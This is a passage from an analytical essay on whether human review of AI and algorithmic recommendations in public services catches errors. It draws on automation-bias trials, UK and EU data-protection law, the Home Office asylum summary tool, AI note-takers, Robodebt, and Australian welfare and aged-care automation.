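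Even then, judging first does not fully protect against being swayed. The dermatologists had all recorded an answer before seeing the model's, and 15 of 23 still gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the model. But if Mr Shah has to enter "pay" or "refuse" before the recommendation appears, an auditor can see how often he changes his mind and whether the changes are improvements. Asking him later would be less reliable. In a study of 185 medical students, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that accuracy improved for 65 after they used AI and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had swayed them, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

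Everett and colleagues also noticed that physicians could influence the model. They had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it sometimes drew on that answer in its own analysis. An authority that wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore withhold the official's view from it, since an instruction to ignore that view may not work.

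The effect of time is harder to estimate, because none of these trials randomized it. The physicians in Pakistan averaged twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed bad advice, so time alone doesn't prevent the problem. The law students had up to ten minutes, while the court's attorneys spend four. Worledge and colleagues point out that a tighter limit could make assistance look better, because unaided reviewers would miss more. It could also leave assisted reviewers no time to open the citations. Their study can't show which effect would be larger, so an authority that plans to give its officials four minutes should test the system under that limit.

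### Analysis without a recommendation

Nearly all of this evidence concerns recommendations. Far fewer studies have tested analysis alone, although many authorities consider it safer. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested one form of it with the department that runs Colorado's unemployment insurance. Officials there decide whether people lost their jobs through no fault of their own, and often have to send questions to the worker and the employer when their accounts conflict. The researchers used language models to build a system that suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The official selects among these topics, and the system drafts questions about them but does not recommend whether to pay benefits.

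A randomised trial on old claims compared questions from the system alone, from officials using it, and from officials working unaided, all scored by quality-assurance staff. The system's questions were much better than those in the historical files, and the officials who used it rated it highly. But it improved neither quality nor speed compared with officials working unaided, although it may have reduced differences between officials. A department that looked only at the historical files and the officials' ratings would have had reason to buy the system. Officials probably take more care in a trial than in their ordinary work, which would explain why the historical questions were easier to improve on.

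Worledge and colleagues cite another test, by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting may have done better because it leaves the whole document in front of the reader.

Neither study measured how often people miss a fact that the analysis leaves out, which is Ms Lane's worry. Researchers can test a wrong recommendation by planting one and seeing who signs it. They could test analysis in a similar way, by removing the employer's letter from a summary and counting how many officials still find it. Until someone does, there is little basis for assuming that officials who receive analysis decide more for themselves than those who receive a recommendation.

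### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose Ms Lane's council gives Mr Shah 400 recommendations to review, and 5% of them, or 20, are wrong. He catches 30% of the wrong ones, or six, and signs the other 14. If that were all he did, his review would reduce the errors from 20 to 14.

But he also overturns some correct recommendations. If he overturns 2% of the 380 correct ones, he adds 7.6 errors on average, which is more than the six he caught. The council has then paid him to review 400 files and ends up with an average of 21.6 errors instead of 20.

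In general, review reduces the number of errors only if the share of wrong recommendations multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate is larger than the share of correct ones multiplied by the rate at which he wrongly overturns them. With 5% wrong and a catch rate of 30%, he can afford to overturn no more than about 1.6% of the correct ones. The balance depends heavily on how good the system is:

| Wrong recommendations out of 400 | Caught (30%) | Correct ones overturned (2%) | Errors after review |
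|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (1%) | 1.2 | 7.9 | 10.7 |
| 20 (5%) | 6 | 7.6 | 21.6 |
| 80 (20%) | 24 | 6.4 | 62.4 |

The same reviewer improves decisions considerably when the system is poor but makes them worse when it is good. The table is based on the assumption that his habits stay the same as the system changes. The food-stamp caseworkers did not noticeably adjust when the system made more mistakes, though other people might become more careful.

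Some errors do more harm than others, and a simple count ignores this. If the 20 wrong recommendations are all wrongful refusals, Mr Shah saves six people from losing rent money, and the 7.6 new errors are payments to people who didn't qualify. A council could reasonably accept that exchange, but it should say so openly rather than claim that review makes its decisions more accurate.

The council could also have Mr Shah review fewer files. Suppose it can identify 100 recommendations that contain 15 of the 20 errors. If he reviews only those, he catches 4.5 errors and adds 1.7, so the total falls to 17.2. He also has four times as long for each file, which may raise his catch rate. But choosing the 100 is difficult, and Ms Lane's claim could easily be one of the five errors in the other 300.

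An auditor could not spot Mr Shah's weakness from how often he agrees with the system, because he approves about 386 of the 400 recommendations (just under 97%) and a perfect reviewer would approve 380 (95%). The council would have to mix files with known answers into his ordinary ones, or have someone else decide a sample of claims without seeing the recommendation or his decision. Unlike his signature, either test would show whether he catches the system's mistakes.

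### Where the law draws the line

Who decides matters under European data-protection law because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Safeguards then apply, usually including the rights to have a person step in and to contest the result.

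In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be a solely automated decision, even if a bank employee, not the scoring company, refuses the loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-reference agency. The ruling applies if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the lender could not explain it and the agency would have no duty to.

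The ruling concerned a statistical score, but its reasoning also applies to recommendations from other systems. If a vendor's software rated Ms Lane's claim and the council refused nearly everyone with a low rating, the rating might count as the decision. The court did not say how strong the influence has to be. Trials like the one in Dane County could help measure that influence, because they compare decisions made with and without a score. How often officials agree with a score would be misleading on its own, since an official who agrees with an accurate score may have reached the same view without it.

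The EDPS goes further, though it offers this as good practice and not as an interpretation of the law. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding and to build in effective oversight. It cites a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to class suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but often followed the tool. The presumption is useful because it puts the burden on the organisation instead of the suspect, and only the organisation can run the tests.

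In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate significant decisions. The proposal would also make clear that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The safeguards would remain, but companies could more easily automate decisions without involving a person. The proposal is separate from the regulation that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

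In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organisations to make significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses especially sensitive information, such as health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision can therefore count as solely automated even if a person merely clicks "approve", which was the most obvious way around the old rule.

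The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in draft guidance that it updated on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
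- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person must review the decision before the organisation applies it, and designing the system does not count as review. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved. In one of the regulator's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the manager who reviews the data and issues a warning is meaningfully involved. An online recruiter that filters out applicants without meaningful human involvement is making a significant automated decision.

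The legal test is whether a person had a real opportunity to decide differently. Mr Shah would fail it on the day he has ninety claims to close and no access to the letter. With more time and access to the letter, he would probably pass, but he could still sign most of the wrong recommendations. The physicians in Pakistan had training, authority, other sources to consult and time to use them, and erroneous advice still lowered their scores. The test is sensible for a single decision, and a court can apply it using evidence about caseloads and permissions, but it doesn't measure whether a council's officials catch enough errors to be worth relying on.

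Under the ICO's guidance, a system does not make a decision when it just applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The council could argue that its overnight program only does this when it compares Ms Lane's average income with £1,500. The argument might fail, because the ICO also lists refusing a benefit among the decisions with legal effect. If it succeeded, the odd result would be that Ms Lane lost the safeguards because the software was too crude to evaluate her circumstances.

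Under the guidance, occasional spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Sending only the doubtful files to a person has the same problem. If Mr Shah reviewed only the 100 riskiest recommendations, the other 300 would count as solely automated, assuming that the system evaluated the claims and did not merely apply a fixed rule. The council could still do this lawfully if it treated those 300 as delegated decisions and gave the claimants the required safeguards, including a way to reach a person afterwards. Calling these decisions delegated also seems more accurate than having Mr Shah sign all 300.

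## Who gives the reasons when AI prepares the record?

Mr Shah's signature on a refusal shows that he approved it, but not why. If Ms Lane asks for a review, the tribunal will look for his reasons in the file, perhaps months later, when he has closed hundreds of other claims and no longer remembers hers. Accident investigators and courts that review officials' decisions also rely largely on what people wrote down, because they weren't present when somebody made the decision. Accountability requires officials to explain and justify their conduct, and an official who relies on a false record may give a false explanation without knowing it.

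Records also affect people who never ask for a review. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues tested an AI note-taker with four social workers in South Korea. They point out that social-work notes determine who is eligible for help and shape whose needs the welfare system recognises. The next person to read the notes may never have met the client.

### Three tasks with different risks

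Summarising evidence before a decision changes what the official knows. When the summary Mr Shah receives omits the employer's letter, he can write his own honest reasons and still wrongly refuse Ms Lane. A reviewer who reads only those reasons will not see that the letter was omitted.

Reasons drafted after a decision don't change the outcome, but they can misstate how the official reached it, as the false sentence about Ms Lane's back pay did.

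Drafting reasons before anyone has decided is the riskiest of the three. Reasons have to support an outcome, so the software must choose one before it can write them. A finished refusal letter is therefore a recommendation with arguments attached, though the provider might call it preparatory work, which the EU exempts from its high-risk rules. Mr Shah reads the best available case for refusing before he has considered whether to pay.

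He also has a practical reason to agree with the software, even though he has full authority to disagree and his manager has never told him to follow it. Suppose he has six hours for 60 claims, each with a draft letter. Checking and signing a letter takes him four minutes, and replacing it takes twenty, so he can replace seven letters and still finish all 60 claims. If eight of the drafts are wrong, he has to sign one of them or leave some claims undecided.

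### The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model for the first of these tasks. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of an asylum seeker's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two units that decide claims, run in two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

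Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took roughly 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions from each group, found that similar proportions met its standards, and concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse.

The second finding is weaker than it seems because officials saw only summaries that had already been checked. Technical specialists first reviewed all of them and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore provides no evidence about what officials do with a faulty summary, which is the main thing a ministry needs to know before it stops checking every summary.

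The Home Office also acknowledges that it chose the two units because they were available, relied on officials' reports of their own work, and had too few cases to test whether outcomes differed for every group of claimants. It looked for over-reliance by interviewing users, none of whom thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. Their answers offer little reassurance, because the Los Angeles caseworkers who tested chatbots of varying accuracy could hardly tell the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones.

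In the survey that the Home Office analysed, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Critics often cite this finding, but only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% is probably six officials. Byline Times (2025) relays a report that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information.

### What happened after the rollout

The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. Norris (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Asylum* that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that this requirement is hard to reconcile with the promised time saving, because the 23 minutes came out of the time officials spent on transcripts. The objection is good but not conclusive, because the tool is partly meant to help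 officials refamiliarise themselves with a case, so someone could read the transcript once and later use the summary instead of rereading it. The Home Office did not measure how often officials did this and how often they skipped the transcript.

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first assessment. At a second stage, they examined 56 summaries and failed 30, about 15% of the original sample.

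Open Rights Group, the British digital-rights organisation that gathered these figures, contrasts them with the pilot's 9% and concludes that errors are now more common. That may be true, but the two checks applied different tests. According to a freedom of information reply reported by Illingworth, a summary now fails if specialists find it useless for orienting themselves in the case or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. Under the new rule, an accurate and readable summary of Ms Lane's file could pass without mentioning the employer's letter.

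The sample was also small. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that it made up 0.3% of the summaries produced in those months. The estimate is based on about 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. The same investigation found that average monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period a year earlier. Many things affect that number, so it doesn't show that the summaries slowed anyone down, but ministers would also find it hard to use as evidence of a saving.

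In the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that officials do not have to check a summary against the transcript. An official could obey the minister's instruction to read everything and still never compare the two. Claimants are the most likely to notice that something important is missing, but they cannot make the comparison either. The Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI, and they have no chance to see or correct the summary, although they may correct the interview record.

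The legal position is unsettled. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion that the campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned from barristers, concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools was likely to be unlawful, but it is legal advice, not a court ruling. One concern, the Electronic Immigration Network reports, is that officials who rely on summaries may overlook evidence they are legally required to consider. Johari (2026) highlights the opinion's point that the tool writes a new account instead of indexing the claimant's own words, and does not show where the two differ.

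The UK borders inspectorate may examine the Home Office's OpenAI-based asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing its topics for next year. The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them find information in interview records and policy.

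A refused claimant can appeal to an immigration tribunal, but the judge may start from an AI summary too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges have trained on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, which can summarise the evidence, list the disputed issues and put them into a template for the decision. The judges must not use it for analysis, but a list of issues determines what the judgment will discuss. Filling in the template before the hearing therefore comes close to drafting reasons before anyone has decided the case. If the official's and the judge's summaries omit the same fact, the appeal may not correct the mistake.

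### Notes by people who were in the room

Social workers, doctors and police officers were usually present at the meeting or incident that the software describes, so they can check the draft against their own memory. This is a real protection, but it weakens the longer they wait to read the draft.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription tools, which social workers use to record conversations and turn them into notes. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that social workers welcomed the time they saved, but the institute considered current approaches to evaluating the tools "limited and light-touch".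 The campaign group CARE (2026) reports that some official records contained mistaken warnings that a person was having suicidal thoughts. These interviews can't establish how often such errors occur, but a single error could affect a family for years. In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, provided that somebody reviews the output properly.

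*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services, and includes an example of what proper review can prevent. One participant told of a social worker who asked Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described "something completely different". The participant said the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. The story is second-hand and lacks detail. The social worker probably caught the error because she knew the assessment, and a colleague who took over the case with only the summary would have had less reason to suspect it.

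Participants in the same study described a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. They also said that council staff secretly paste case notes into ChatGPT. The council may then hold no copy of the AI's draft, and a reviewer who finds an error will struggle to tell where it came from.

AI can also fill gaps in the record. The South Korean social workers reported that their note-taker showed them information they had missed during client interviews. A fair comparison of AI and human notes would therefore also count what people leave out of their own.

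Asgari and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for a company that makes AI note-taking software, had clinicians check nearly 13,000 sentences that language models had written in summaries of medical consultations. The models had made up something in 1.47% of the sentences and left out 3.45% of the content that clinicians checked for. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing something made up, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one invention. A doctor who signs thirty such notes a day would have to catch inventions in seven or eight of them.

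A police report is supposed to be the officer's own account, and prosecutors rely on it. Axon, an American maker of body cameras, sells software called Draft One that writes a first draft from the camera's audio. An officer who reads the draft before writing anything may pick up details from it that he did not notice at the time. The promised time saving is also doubtful. In a randomised trial covering 755 reports in an American police department, Adams and colleagues (2024) found that AI assistance did not significantly reduce the time officers spent writing. The trial did not measure the reports' accuracy.

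The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, so nobody could later tell which sentences the officer had written. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police agencies to disclose on a report that AI helped write it, and to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. They must also record who used the software and which footage it drew on, and the officer must sign a statement that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The signature adds little to what officers already did. The stored draft is more useful, because a defence lawyer who obtains it can ask the officer why he changed a sentence or left it alone.

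### Two withdrawn court orders

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants.

Both judges explained themselves in letters to the office that administers the federal courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law-school intern in his New Jersey chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. His chambers banned such use, but he had communicated the ban only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order from public documents in the case. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Wingate's office had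 no rules on generative AI.

The two judges gave nearly identical accounts. Each said that their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but that an early draft had gone onto the public docket without any of these checks. A language model may make this mistake more likely, because its first draft can look finished, while a clerk's early draft often has gaps and reminders in it.

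The judges accepted responsibility up to a point. Wingate called the filing a mistake and wrote that it was his job to ensure that the cases in his opinions were accurate. Neals described the release as human error and acknowledged a judicial responsibility for accuracy. Both also said they had taken action over the conduct of the junior involved. Senator Grassley, who had asked the judges for an explanation, argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that the role of an intern or a clerk helps explain the errors but ultimately does not matter, because a lawyer could not excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He is right that the judges must answer for the errors, but their explanations were still useful because they showed which step had failed and what each chambers would change.

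In both cases the defendants' lawyers, who could compare the order with the filings, raised the problem. An asylum claimant cannot check a summary that the Home Office never shows her.

### A junior can answer questions about a draft

Defenders of AI drafting reply that judges, ministers and senior doctors have always signed text that juniors wrote. Nobody thinks a judge's reasons are false because a clerk wrote the first draft. The reply is correct but incomplete, since what matters is whether the person who signs knows the reasons and accepts them as their own.

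But the person who signs can question a junior. If a trainee had drafted Ms Lane's refusal, Mr Shah could ask her whether she had considered the employer's letter. She might say that she never saw it, or that she read it and thought the back pay was regular income. Either way, he would know what to do next. She could be mistaken or lying, but she wrote the draft, she can point to the page she relied on, and she risks her job if she makes things up. A language model's answer to the same question may have little to do with how it produced the draft. Judge Neals could trace the errors in his order to an intern, but he would have learned little by asking ChatGPT where they came from.

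The contrast with a trainee isn't complete, because trainees forget, leave and invent tidy explanations after the event. Mr Shah's council could also run a test on the model that nobody can run on a trainee, by giving it the same file with and without the employer's letter and seeing whether the draft changes. Illingworth tried something related with the asylum tool, rebuilding its instructions as best he could and running them a hundred times to see how the summaries varied. A proper test requires the exact instructions, the version of the model and the documents it received. Outsiders can't run one on the asylum tool because the Home Office has refused to publish its instructions.

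Being able to question the drafter is especially important when a document is too long for one person to check line by line. In July 2025, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a government centre for nuclear research, announced that they would use AI to compile the engineering and safety reports that accompany applications to build and run nuclear plants, and that people would review the results. The announcement did not include a measured error rate. A regulator that doubts an assumption in such a report asks the applicant's engineers to defend it. Engineers who wrote the passage should remember which alternatives they rejected and why, but those who only reviewed it may know only that it looked reasonable. The danger is therefore fairly small when software copies a pipe's dimensions into the required format, and much greater when it writes the argument that a risk is acceptable.

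### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Links to sources have the most direct evidence, but it is mixed. The law students who reviewed debt claims did well with them, while the dermatologists often trusted citations that seemed to support a wrong answer. The asylum summaries in the Home Office's pilot had no links because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they saved little time because the links were missing. A companion tool that searches country policy provided references, and users considered the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries. The Home Office did not report how often users opened the references.

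A list of every document in the file, marking those the software had not used, would cover what links miss and would have pointed Mr Shah to the employer's letter. It would be easy to produce, but it would not help when a single long transcript contains both facts the software used and facts it left out.

Keeping drafts has not been tested in a trial, and it would not prevent an error at the time, but it allows people to investigate afterwards. The Home Office's specialists could fail 22% of the summaries in their sample only because the summaries had been kept. Judge Wingate removed his flawed order from public view, but it can still be read as an exhibit to a motion. An authority that keeps drafts can also measure how much its officials change them. Mr Shah's manager should ask for an explanation if he signs 300 AI-written notes in a month without changing a word.

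The evidence for noting reasons before drafting is indirect. In the trial where some doctors recorded their own assessment first, doing so showed no benefit, but the model was usually right. The stronger argument is that the note gives a reviewer a record to check the finished letter against. If Mr Shah has to type "refuse: average income over limit, no exception considered" before the model writes anything, the false sentence about the back pay would stand out when a reviewer compares the two. Mr Shah might also notice while typing that he had not considered the exception. The step takes perhaps a minute. It also stops the software from choosing the outcome, so it is the obvious protection against drafts that arrive before a decision.

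After issuing a flawed order, Judge Wingate introduced a second clerk's review and required staff to attach a printout of every case they cite. The printouts will expose citations to nonexistent cases but not invented quotations from a defendant, which someone has to check against the filings. The second clerk might do this if she has time.

Showing the record to the person it concerns has worked in practice, though no trial has measured it here. But an asylum claimant may need a translator and a lawyer to check a summary, and every round of corrections takes time. Checking and correcting a one-page summary of a benefit claim takes little time or money. If the council had sent Ms Lane its summary before Mr Shah opened her file, she could have seen in a minute that her employer's letter was missing.

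## Which decisions can be delegated to a system?

If the council had sent Ms Lane its summary, she could have corrected it before Mr Shah decided her claim. When software decides a claim overnight, no official is waiting to hear from the claimant, so the council has to settle in advance which claims software can safely decide. To do that, it needs to know how often the software makes mistakes, what happens to the people affected, and how the council would find out about them. An error rate of 1% would be acceptable for renewing library cards but alarming in a system that stops people's rent money.

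### What makes a decision low-risk

An official adds most when he might notice something that software would miss, and when missing it would do lasting damage. Delegation is therefore safest where there is little to notice and where mistakes are cheap to put right. That gives an authority five things to check:

- Fixed rules: once the facts are clear, the law allows only one outcome.
- Reliable data: the system's figures are correct, and they answer the question that the rule asks.
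- Small and reversible harm: a wrong result costs the person little, and the authority can undo it completely.
- An outcome in the person's favour: the system grants what the person asked for and leaves refusals to officials.
- Review that people actually use: most people who get a wrong result challenge it and have it corrected.

A council can test most of these before it starts using the system. Two officials could separately decide the same 200 old claims, and if they disagree on more than a handful, the rules aren't fixed in practice. Staff can compare a sample of the system's figures with the original documents. They should judge the harm of a mistake by its effect on the claimant it would hurt most. Testing whether review works is harder, because staff have to look for wrong decisions that nobody challenged.

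Refusing Ms Lane fails nearly all of these checks. The exception for one-off payments leaves a choice open, her payslips don't show what she normally earns, and she could lose her home if refused. Yet the same overnight program could safely approve a claimant whose verified income is £700 a month. An authority therefore has to judge separately whether each outcome of a scheme can be delegated.

Strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. A council might accept slightly unreliable data when renewing parking permits, because a wrong result does little harm. But where a statute requires an official to use discretion, such strengths do not replace legal permission to delegate the decision.

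### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefit affair

Robodebt ran on simple rule-based software. Bill Shorten, a later minister for government services, said the scheme relied on a single fact, that the income people had declared didn't match an average based on their annual tax records (iTnews, *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*). The scheme automated everything from matching the data to issuing the debt notice.

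Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the other half. His annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The software would treat him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight he claimed, when he had earned nothing. Annual income does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so the result was wrong even though the fixed rule and exact arithmetic could have made the scheme look ideal for automation. The person who received the notice had to find old payslips to disprove it. The royal commission concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

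The Dutch childcare-benefit affair was different because officials did look at individual cases. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back everything it had paid them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a self-learning statistical model that scored applications for risk and used nationality as one factor. An official examined the high-scoring applications without knowing why the model had picked them. Much of the harm came from harsh recovery rules, which changing the model would not have softened. Because the authority could later reclaim the money it had paid, an approval gave parents little protection from debt.

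### Benefits that software went on cancelling

Australian job seekers must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks in return for their benefit. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people who repeatedly fail to do so collect demerit points, then lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and finally the benefit itself. They cannot go back on it for four weeks. A large, mostly automated computer system runs the scheme.

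In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published an account of what went wrong, titled *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. According to the report, officials at the last stage originally had to decide only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If an official was not satisfied that there was one, by law the agency "must" reduce or cancel the payment. The official recorded the failure, and the software cancelled the benefit.

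In April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law, and officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanation gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. But nobody changed the software, which went on cancelling the benefit as soon as an official recorded a failure, and officials never considered the new question. The agencies unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 people in this way before the department stopped in July 2024. Another 45 people lost theirs after that, under a related power that the department did not pause until September.

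An official had looked at all 964 cases, so someone reading a file might well have thought that he had made the decision to cancel. He had decided only that there was no good excuse, and the step from there to cancellation was delegated to the system. Delegating that step was defensible while the law left no choice, but not after a one-word change to the law allowed discretion.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations told the Ombudsman that it meant the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers drafting the amendment knew about the automation. The lawyers had not designed the amendment to support automated decisions, and they assumed that the policy staff understood what it did. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports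 that the error came to light only in September 2023, when outside lawyers advising on something else raised it, and that the department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations.

Few people are likely to have found the fault through an appeal, because they would have had to know that an official should have considered a further question. The harm was also severe, because the benefit for a single adult was already below the A$978 a fortnight that researchers had estimated as the poverty line. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) gives the repayments as A$872,963.80 to 604 people, or about A$1,445 each, which is roughly what a person loses in the four-week wait. That amount doesn't cover a missed rent payment or its consequences. The Commonwealth Ombudsman returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Fairness in the Targeted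 Compliance Framework* (2025). The Point reports that he concluded the department's approach to putting things right was not fair and reasonable.

In DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the head of the department accepted all the August recommendations and promised not to resume cancellations until it could clearly show that the process complied with the law. The government then announced A$44 million for the scheme, largely for human decision-makers. Cancellations were due to resume on 26 October 2026. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that the department had not adequately shown how it would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. It also reported more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. This figure probably counts something different from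 the 964 unlawful cancellations, which fell under a single provision, but it gives an idea of how many people a new fault could affect.

An authority could guard against this kind of failure with little effort by listing the legal provision behind each automated step. Whenever that provision changes, it could switch the step off until a lawyer and an engineer have both approved the step. The Ombudsman recommended a similar but weaker safeguard, a written guide for staff at the start of drafting, setting out who must check the automated systems.

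### An aged-care tool that assessors cannot override

The Australian government deliberately removed the human decision from its system for allocating home care. Since November 2025, older people who want subsidised help at home have applied to the Support at Home programme. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, mental and social needs. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and a second sets the person's priority in the queue. According to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), the tool classifies people with a rules-based algorithm, so it is neither a language model nor a model that learns as it runs.

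Assessors cannot change either result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains that they still help write the support plan and approve some services, but within the limits the algorithms set. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an October 2025 email about override. Officials with delegated authority formally make the decision, but the law requires them to follow the prescribed rules, so their approval is nominal.

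The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can mean a difference of A$5,300 to A$20,000. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a critique first published by The Conversation, the levels are based on experts' estimates of how much support particular questionnaire answers implied. Ideally, the designers would have assessed a large number of people, recorded the care each of them needed, and checked whether that care produced good results, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. The questionnaire also combines 11 separate tools, each with its own error rate, and the errors can accumulate.

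The tool meets the criterion of fixed rules only because the government wrote a formula for a question that used to require judgement. Two assessors who enter the same answers will get the same funding level, but they might still disagree about how much help the person needs, which is what the funding is for. An assessor who thinks a result is too low can change it only by changing the answers. Some may be tempted to describe a person as frailer than she is, which would make the record wrong as well.

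The government has a serious case for the design, because funding is limited and assessors who meet the person but don't manage the budget have good reason to be generous. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, defended the reforms by saying the previous system had allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. If that is right, some people went without because assessors gave others too much, and those people are less visible than someone who complains about a low score. But an authority can control generous overrides without banning them. It can require written reasons, check a sample, and look for assessors whose overrides all go in one direction.

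### What the aged-care reviews can tell

People made 834 requests for internal review of their assessments in the programme's first months. If assessments continued at the previous year's rate of more than 200,000 a year, that is about one request for every hundred people assessed, although the comparison is rough. The Aged Care Guide, an information site for older people, gives outcomes for 541 requests. Reviewers confirmed 92 results and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing.

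Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the results that they either confirmed or altered. This figure can't be applied to everyone, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. The results of the 99% who did not ask can't be assumed correct either, because reviews miss errors that nobody challenges.

The department blamed assessors for disputed results. Some of the blame may be fair, because an algorithm given wrong answers will produce the wrong funding level. But the department had taken away the assessors' power to act when a result looked odd, which is how many data errors are found. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian, the Ombudsman later found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. If unqualified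 people were entering the answers, the department would be responsible for that too.

### The Ombudsman's findings and the political response

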